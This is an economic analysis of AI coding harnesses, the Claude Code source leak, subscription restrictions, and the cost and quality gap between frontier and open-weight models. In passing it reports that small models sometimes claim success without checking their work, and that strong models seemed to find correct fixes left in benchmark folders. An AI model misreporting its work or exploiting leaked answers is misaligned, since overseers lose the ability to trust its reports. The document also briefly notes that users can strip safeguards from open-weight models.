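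The leaked Claude Code source is usually put at 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files, and Nolan (2026) gives a similar figure. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a summary of community analyses, counts only about 163,000 lines, so the total must depend on what counts as a line of source. Readers could study the working parts of a leading commercial harness, including about 40 tools, the permission system and the way Claude Code coordinates several agents. They also found features that Anthropic hadn't released, including Kairos, an agent that keeps working in the background, and autoDream, which tidies up stored memory between sessions. The package did not include the weights of the Claude models.

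Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub. The company's takedown requests initially covered over 8,000 of them.

Claude Code's position did not weaken, at least at first, after any competitor could read its code, which suggests that secrecy had not been protecting it. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, right after the exposure, and its share of the businesses in Ramp's payment data was about nine percentage points higher in September than in April. Claw Code, the volunteers' rewrite, attracted great curiosity, but there is no sign that large companies have replaced Claude Code with it.

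Little besides the timing suggests that copying caused the slower growth of the third quarter, which came just when rivals would have finished absorbing what they had read. OpenAI, the main beneficiary of that weak quarter, already had a capable harness whose code was public, and Mowshowitz's explanation was that rivals' models had improved. Codex did copy Claude Code's hook names, but those names appear in Anthropic's public documentation.

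Claude Code's source may have contained little that competitors could copy to improve performance. Harnesses built by developers who had never seen Anthropic's code were already beating Claude Code with the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and mini-SWE-agent later matched Claude Code on code repair in Liu and Han's tests.

This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether harness secrets matter, though not a clean one. Copyright would have discouraged established companies from using the code directly. Harnesses also change so fast that a copy from March is soon out of date. Business spending on AI was growing so quickly that a modest loss of customers could have gone unnoticed. A rival without a harness may also have learned a lot from the code, even if its sales are not visible yet.

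Still, a large effect should have been visible. Customers most likely stay with Claude Code for things they couldn't get from its source code, such as Claude models at subscription prices, their company's existing approvals and steady updates. We can learn very little from the exposure about how useful the harness is.

### Claude subscriptions in other harnesses

Anthropic has been stricter about the use of its subscriptions in other companies' harnesses than about people reading its code. A subscription buys far more tokens than the same money spent through the API, so people wanted to use their subscriptions in whichever harness they liked best. Some used them in OpenCode, which could log in to Anthropic's servers as if it were Claude Code. Anthropic blocked that in January 2026.

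In April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw and similar tools under its subscriptions. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary chat apps and can work around the clock. Its users could still choose Claude, but they had to pay for the extra usage or buy tokens through the API. Anthropic scheduled separate billing for this kind of use to begin in June.

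The company said the reason was cost, because it had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use them and its computing capacity was limited. This is believable, since an agent that runs all night is an extreme case of heavy use on a flat fee. By one estimate, a $200 plan can consume $5,000 of computing. If that figure refers to API prices and the gross margin is between 65% and 85%, as readers of Anthropic's prospectus have inferred, such a subscriber would cost between $750 and $1,750 a month to serve.

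But cost doesn't explain the whole policy. A subscriber who reaches the plan's limit in Claude Code may cost Anthropic as much as one who reaches it in OpenCode, but in January only the OpenCode user lost the discount. Anthropic has other reasons to prefer Claude Code users. OpenCode users can switch to another lab's model from a menu, while Claude Code users who want GPT normally have to learn another product. Anthropic also sees more of what happens in its own harness. Separate billing fits the cost explanation better than the block did, because it lets people keep the harness they prefer and charges them for what it uses.

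OpenAI did the opposite and let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in OpenCode and other outside harnesses. In February 2026 it also hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. OpenAI would have faced similar costs from heavy users, so its choice suggests that a lab can bear them if it wants to. It was then behind Anthropic in coding and had more to gain from attracting developers who resented Anthropic's limits. Six months later it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, so its openness did not extend to a harness owned by a rival lab.

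| Date | Lab and harness | What the lab restricted | Its stated reason | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic, Windsurf | Direct supply of Claude | A rival was about to own it; scarce computing | Slowing a competing product |
| January and April 2026 | Anthropic, OpenCode and OpenClaw | Use of subscriptions | Cost and unusual patterns of use | Keeping people in Claude Code |
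| August 2026 | OpenAI, Cursor | Direct supply, including future models | Musk's companies had broken its terms | Strengthening Codex |

In all three cases, people could still use their own API key and pay for each token. Anthropic could refuse to sell tokens to OpenCode's users if it thought that having them in Claude Code was worth more than the sales. It hasn't done that, although fear of regulators or of angry developers might also hold it back. The restrictions therefore suggest that the labs value a harness enough to reserve a large discount for it and annoy some loyal customers, but not enough to turn away people who pay full price.

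### How far these cases can be trusted

Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code are famous because they grew quickly or because large companies fought over them. A fair test of whether a good harness attracts customers would also include the coding products that started at the same time with similar ideas and found few users, but almost nobody writes about those. Histories of individual products are better for disproving general claims than for establishing them. For example, the source of one harness became public without visible harm, which is enough to show that secrecy isn't always necessary. The sale of one harness for $60 billion is not enough to show that harnesses are usually valuable.

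In August 2026, Cursor released a new Grok model with SpaceX, changed owners and learned that it would lose OpenAI, all in just over two weeks. These events were too close together for their effects to be separated. Most of the revenue figures come from unnamed sources or from companies that were raising money at the time.

Purchase prices are especially hard to interpret. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor included a harness, an editor, a brand that SpaceX soon dropped, a team of researchers, the Composer models, contracts with large companies and records of how developers work. It also included over a million daily users, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), so the price was nearly $60,000 per user. Each user brought in perhaps $2,000 a year at the time of the announcement, so SpaceX must have been paying for growth, staff or data as well, or paying too much. It also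 paid in shares. PitchBook calculated that SpaceX's rumoured valuation of $2 trillion was 125 times its 2025 revenue, while the price of Cursor was 30 times Cursor's revenue. Because its own shares were so expensive, SpaceX could offer a high price and give up only about 3% of itself.

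## Frontier labs against open-weight models

Cursor made itself less dependent on frontier labs by building on Kimi, an open-weight model. Most customers could do something similar without training anything, by renting Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek from a hosting company and running it in a free harness. If a lab's product is a strong advantage, customers should keep paying for it even when an open-weight model would do their work just as well for less.

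### Three months behind, or eight

The length of the lag depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the day a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a company that rules out Chinese models has to use one that is about three months further behind.

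Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag behind frontier models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI reports that the later gap in ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 made more than twice as much difference as the choice of harness typically does. A better harness could therefore make up for part of a four-month lag, but probably not all of it.

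The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. GPT-5.5 led it by 81% to 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 78% to 44% on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which models translate command-line programs into other programming languages.

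*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train for a public test, and its answers can get into the training data by accident. A customer's own work is more like a private test, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to it. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months. British government testers found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

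### Prices and use

Anyone with enough computers can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. That cost varies widely. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. By September the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the best closed one and scored three points lower on a general index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but it also reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices in August to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

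Comparing models by output price alone can also mislead. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5.1 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 at $20. But GLM-5.1 costs $0.26 per million tokens read from the cache, while Opus 5.5 costs $0.20. Cached reads can make up most of the bill in a long session, so much of GLM-5.1's discount could disappear.

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, whose customers switch models unusually easily. Their share was about 20% in 2025 and 69.1% in a later snapshot described in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Yet they account for about 1% of AI spending in Ramp's records. Price explains part of the difference. If closed models cost six times as much per token, open-weight models with 69% of the tokens would bring in about 27% of the money. The rest must come from differences between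 OpenRouter's and Ramp's customers, and from companies that run models on their own machines, which Ramp doesn't count.

### The savings that customers left unclaimed

In 2025 it was puzzling how few people chose open-weight models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked for cases on OpenRouter where customers paid for a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and scored better on public benchmarks. They calculated that switching would have saved those customers between $104 million and $146 million for the year, or 57% to 80% of the platform's total revenue.

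They extend this to the whole market to get their best-known figure, $24.8 billion. They start from Menlo Ventures' estimate that the market was worth $35.1 billion in 2025 and assume that customers could have saved about 70% of it. Other estimates of the market's size and other ways of matching models give totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so the total depends on whether all the other customers chose models in the same way. The calculation also holds prices fixed, but the labs would surely have cut theirs if most of their customers had started to leave.

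The labs' products are unlikely to explain these choices. Nagle and Yue left out subscriptions such as ChatGPT, and OpenRouter's customers usually bring their own harness. Customers who chose the labs' models were paying about six times as much per token as they would for open-weight models, and they were paying for the model alone. Their reasons presumably also influence people who buy Claude Code or Codex, so it would be a mistake to credit all of a lab's sales to its product.

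A better explanation is that public benchmarks miss some differences in quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored five points below Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests, but 16 points below on the private PortBench. A customer who had tried both models on unfamiliar code might have had good reason to pay for Claude.

Public benchmarks can also overstate the closed models' lead. Zheng and colleagues found that the project folders for many coding tasks still contained later versions of the code, including the correct fix. After they removed these, Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate fell by 8 points, Kimi K2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. Some of these drops may be variation between runs, but the strongest model seems to have been the best at finding the answers.

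The work of hosting and maintaining open models deters some companies. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Among those using open models, 51% had one in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. More developers used open models, so the gap across all respondents was smaller, with about 40% having an open model in production and 45% a closed one.

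Poor performance was one of the least common complaints about open models. Developers more often mentioned computing costs, security, and the work of deploying and maintaining a model. Mozilla also found that developers who had given up open models named operational problems more often than those who still used them, while both groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally. Upkeep can't explain the choices on OpenRouter, though, because hosting companies run the open-weight models there for the customer. In an article from MIT Sloan, Nagle compares such companies to Red Hat, which sells support for a free operating system.

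Nagle and Yue also suggest brand loyalty, switching costs and distrust of foreign models as explanations, but say their data can't separate the possible causes. The later rise in open-weight models' share counts against any cause that should have persisted, at least for customers who can switch easily. But some of the rise may have come from new customers and new kinds of work while the original users kept paying for Claude.

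### What a success has to be worth

Whether a frontier model is worth its price depends on what the customer gains from each extra success. Zheng and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, on 350 coding tasks in eight programming languages. Each model attempted every task once. Six of the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
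|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 78.0% | $1,399 | $5.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 270 | 77.1% | $1,082 | $4.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 252 | 72.0% | $291 | $1.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 251 | 71.7% | $81 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 246 | 70.3% | $8.20 | $0.03 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 234 | 66.9% | $634 | $2.71 |

GPT-5.5 cost about $4.00 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about $0.02. Let *v* be the value of a success and *f* the cost of a failure, such as the time an engineer spends discovering that a fix doesn't work. Write *r*₁ and *c*₁ for the dearer model's pass rate and cost per task, and *r*₂ and *c*₂ for the cheaper one's. The dearer model is the better choice if:

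*r*₁*v* − (1 − *r*₁)*f* − *c*₁ > *r*₂*v* − (1 − *r*₂)*f* − *c*₂

which rearranges to:

*v* + *f* > (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

GPT-5.5 solved 27 more tasks and cost $1,391 more, so the right-hand side, the cost of each extra success, is about $51.50.

At $100 an hour, $51.50 pays for about half an hour of an engineer's time. GPT-5.5 is easily worth its price for a repair that would take an engineer an hour. If a success saves 15 minutes and a failure wastes another 15, *v* + *f* is $50 and the two models are about equally good value. Paying for GPT-5.5 would make no sense for sorting support messages, where a mistake may cost a few cents.

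The break-even is less precise than it looks, because each model ran only once. If the two models disagreed on 26% of tasks, as different models did on Liu and Han's hard coding tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rate would be about 2.7 points. If the true difference is within two standard errors of the measured 7.7 points, the break-even is between about $30 and $175.

A customer can also use both models, trying V4 Flash on all 350 tasks and then GPT-5.5 on the 104 that V4 Flash fails. GPT-5.5 solved 27 more tasks overall, so it must have solved at least 27 of those 104. The customer would therefore get at least 273 successes for about $424, less than a third of what GPT-5.5 cost alone. The saving would be smaller if the failed tasks are harder and more expensive than average, as they probably are. The customer also needs a reliable way to recognize failures, which is available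 for software with good tests but not for legal memos.

Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend* describes a different division of labour, in which an expensive model plans and checks the work and a cheap one carries it out. The frontier labs would then handle the hardest steps but only a small share of the tokens. They could still profit if cheaper tasks led customers to run many more of them.

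A newer cheap model can remove the break-even point. In three runs on the same 350 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved an average of 79.8% in OpenClaw for $50. That was slightly more than GPT-5.5 solved, at about 4% of the cost, so no value of *v* + *f* would make GPT-5.5 the better choice on these figures. V4.1 Flash cost six times as much as V4 Flash because it used more tokens and DeepSeek charged more per token. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so a customer would have to repeat the calculation with one of them.

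### Open models in the labs' own harnesses

Users of a popular harness can stay with it while switching to another company's model. Claude Code users can run GLM or another open-weight model by changing one address in the settings, which sends requests to a server compatible with Anthropic's API. Zhipu sells a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, for use in Claude Code and similar tools.

This greatly reduces *s*, the switching cost in the condition for staying with a supplier. A team that replaces Claude with GLM but stays in Claude Code keeps its permission rules, hooks, skills and habits. It still has to test the new model and approve the new supplier, but it avoids most of the other work. In Spolsky's terms, Claude Code becomes a free complement to a rival's model. Anthropic no longer sells tokens to that team, and usage fees provide most of its revenue.

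Replacing Claude with an open-weight model in Claude Code doesn't always go smoothly. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a caching failure made Claude Code much more expensive to run. Anthropic could also restrict Claude Code to Claude models. But customers could then run the open-weight model in a free harness, and mature harnesses tend to get similar results on code repair.

A free harness can outperform the model maker's own. Zheng and colleagues ran three models in seven harnesses, three times each, and the open-source harness Hermes had the highest average pass rate with all three models. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Hermes solved 81.7% of the tasks for $36, while DeepSeek's own harness solved 76.5% for $41.

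Improving a free harness can also cost little. Zheng and colleagues had V4.1 Flash analyze records of failed runs in GenericAgent, another open-source harness, and write one new version of it. This took about eight minutes and cost less than $0.10, and the test that followed cost about $13. The pass rate rose from 71.5% to 74.9%, although the new version may be partly fitted to the test, since the failed runs came from the same tasks.

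### Small models in free harnesses

Companies that can't let their code leave the building need a model small enough to run on their own machines. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, tested three such models on a single data-centre processor. They ran each one in six open-source harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which produced these numbers of solved tasks:

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
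|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores span 44 points across harnesses, but its three best are within 6 points of one another. In SWE-agent, 95% of the model's failures were runs that stalled, looped or used up their budget. Agentless and AutoCodeRover also ran without some of their usual testing, which probably lowered their scores. Devstral-Small, which Mistral developed with the makers of OpenHands, scored 10 points higher in that harness than in any other. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

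The best pairing solved 63 tasks. On the same tasks in OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 68 and GPT-5 had solved 70, but those closed models date from 2025. The small models also used far more tokens. Qwen3-Coder-Next used 15.6 million per solved task in OpenHands, while Zhao and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about 1 million. At that ratio, the small model saves money only if its tokens cost less than about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5's. In 13 of the 18 pairings, the small model solved fewer tasks than either closed model and used more tokens for each one. The token counts for the closed models are rough estimates based on the number of characters in published records.

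Harnesses matter even more for models that run on a laptop. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is an open-source harness for models with one to nine billion parameters. Such models often stop before they have produced the required files, or report success without checking. Mingbird checks the folder where the work should be and doesn't let the model finish if a check fails.

Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three other open harnesses, using four models and 18 tasks per model, for a total of 288 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mingbird averaged 0.886 and the others 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best alternative 0.271. The comparison favours Mingbird because Wang and Huang tested their own harness on their own tasks, and the other harnesses were built for large models in the cloud.

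A second experiment is more convincing, because it changed only one part of the harness and used 18 tasks that had not been used in the design. Switching off five of the six end-of-task checks lowered the average score by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Giving the model the same advice in its instructions did not close the gap. Mingbird's licence allows any competitor to copy the checks.

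These models are no threat to a frontier lab on difficult work. But they suggest that harnesses help the weakest models most. That is bad for a lab relying on its harness for protection, because the customers who gain most from a good harness are those using someone else's cheap model.

### How the labs can respond

The most obvious response is to stay ahead on hard tasks. Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* compares paying for the best model to buying an iPhone when a cheaper phone would do most of the same things. It argues that workers gain so much from small improvements in performance that they will keep paying for the best. This fits Ramp's data, in which most of experienced firms' spending on models goes to expensive ones.

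Frontier labs appear to lead recent open-weight models narrowly in coding and by more elsewhere. Mozilla reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point behind OpenAI's Sol. On a test of professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap can be much larger on very long documents. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

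Mozilla also estimates that closed models could complete half of the tasks that take people about 12 hours, 1.74 times the task length at which open-weight models had the same success rate. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew slightly between late 2025 and spring 2026, so extrapolating from those rates is risky.

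*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Both models came out around the start of the quarter in which that growth slowed, so cheap competition may have contributed to the slowdown. It was unlikely to be the main reason, because open-weight models still had a tiny share of spending in Ramp's data in October, and OpenAI was gaining customers over the same months.

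A lab could charge for finished work instead of tokens. The customer would then have no reason to care which model did the job, but the choice would still affect the lab's profit. If the lab charged $20 for each successful repair and nothing for a failure, the *Claw-SWE-Bench* figures imply that it would earn an average of $11.60 per attempt using GPT-5.5, while a rival using V4 Flash would earn $14.03. The frontier model becomes more profitable only when the price plus the seller's cost of a failure exceeds the same $51.50. Selling results therefore helps a lab when the work is expensive, but gives it a reason to use a cheap model itself for routine work.

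Controls for large companies are currently a stronger defence. According to Mozilla, closed models come with security certificates, compliance with American health-privacy rules and an option to keep no customer data. SlashData found that the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. This would fit with packaged controls mattering most to large companies, though those companies may also have policies against Chinese models.

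This advantage isn't exclusive to the labs, however, because a cloud company can put the same certificates and controls around an open-weight model. Amazon already has a cloud business and its own model, Ergo. If customers choose a product for its controls, much of the profit may go to the company that already has their contract.

Price cuts are a more direct answer, but they would have to be large. For a customer with *v* + *f* of $20, GPT-5.5 would have had to cost $1.57 per task, 61% less than it did, to compete with V4 Flash. A lab that cut its best model's price that far would also lose revenue from customers willing to pay full price. It would do better to offer a separate cheap model, such as OpenAI's Luna, which OpenRouter's customers use heavily.

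CAISI's cost comparison suggests that a frontier lab can keep price-sensitive customers by offering a small closed model. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar overall ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, so customers who wanted that level of ability could get a competitive price without leaving OpenAI. The lab's margin is much thinner on the small model than on its best one.

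Finally, a lab can sell its rivals' models through its own product, as SpaceX does in Grok Build, the former Cursor. Another lab can stop supplying such a product, as OpenAI decided to do, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, so open-weight models are the safest to resell. However, they are hard to resell at a profit, because a customer who thinks the mark-up is too high can rent the same model from a hosting company and use a free harness. The reseller can therefore charge only as much extra as its own product is worth to that customer. If Anthropic offered GLM inside Claude Code at a mark-up, the sales would be a fairly direct measure of how much people will pay for the harness.

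Makers of open-weight models have trouble earning money too. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers, which helps the model spread but gives those companies much of the revenue.

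### Washington and the research bill

Labs can also ask governments to restrict their rivals. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cites one observer's view that the heads of American labs would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they considered those models a serious threat. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

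Lobbying for restrictions on open-weight models is weak evidence that a lab fears their competition, because there are also safety reasons for restrictions. A lab may believe the safety arguments and also profit from them. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Semafor notes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

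Cheap open-weight models may also depend on the labs they compete with. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if open-weight models are trained on closed models' outputs, as some people allege, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp." In that case, a price war that left the closed labs with less to spend on research would eventually slow progress on open-weight models as well. State subsidies could delay that slowdown for Chinese developers, but Artzi stresses that outsiders can't tell how much support those companies receive.
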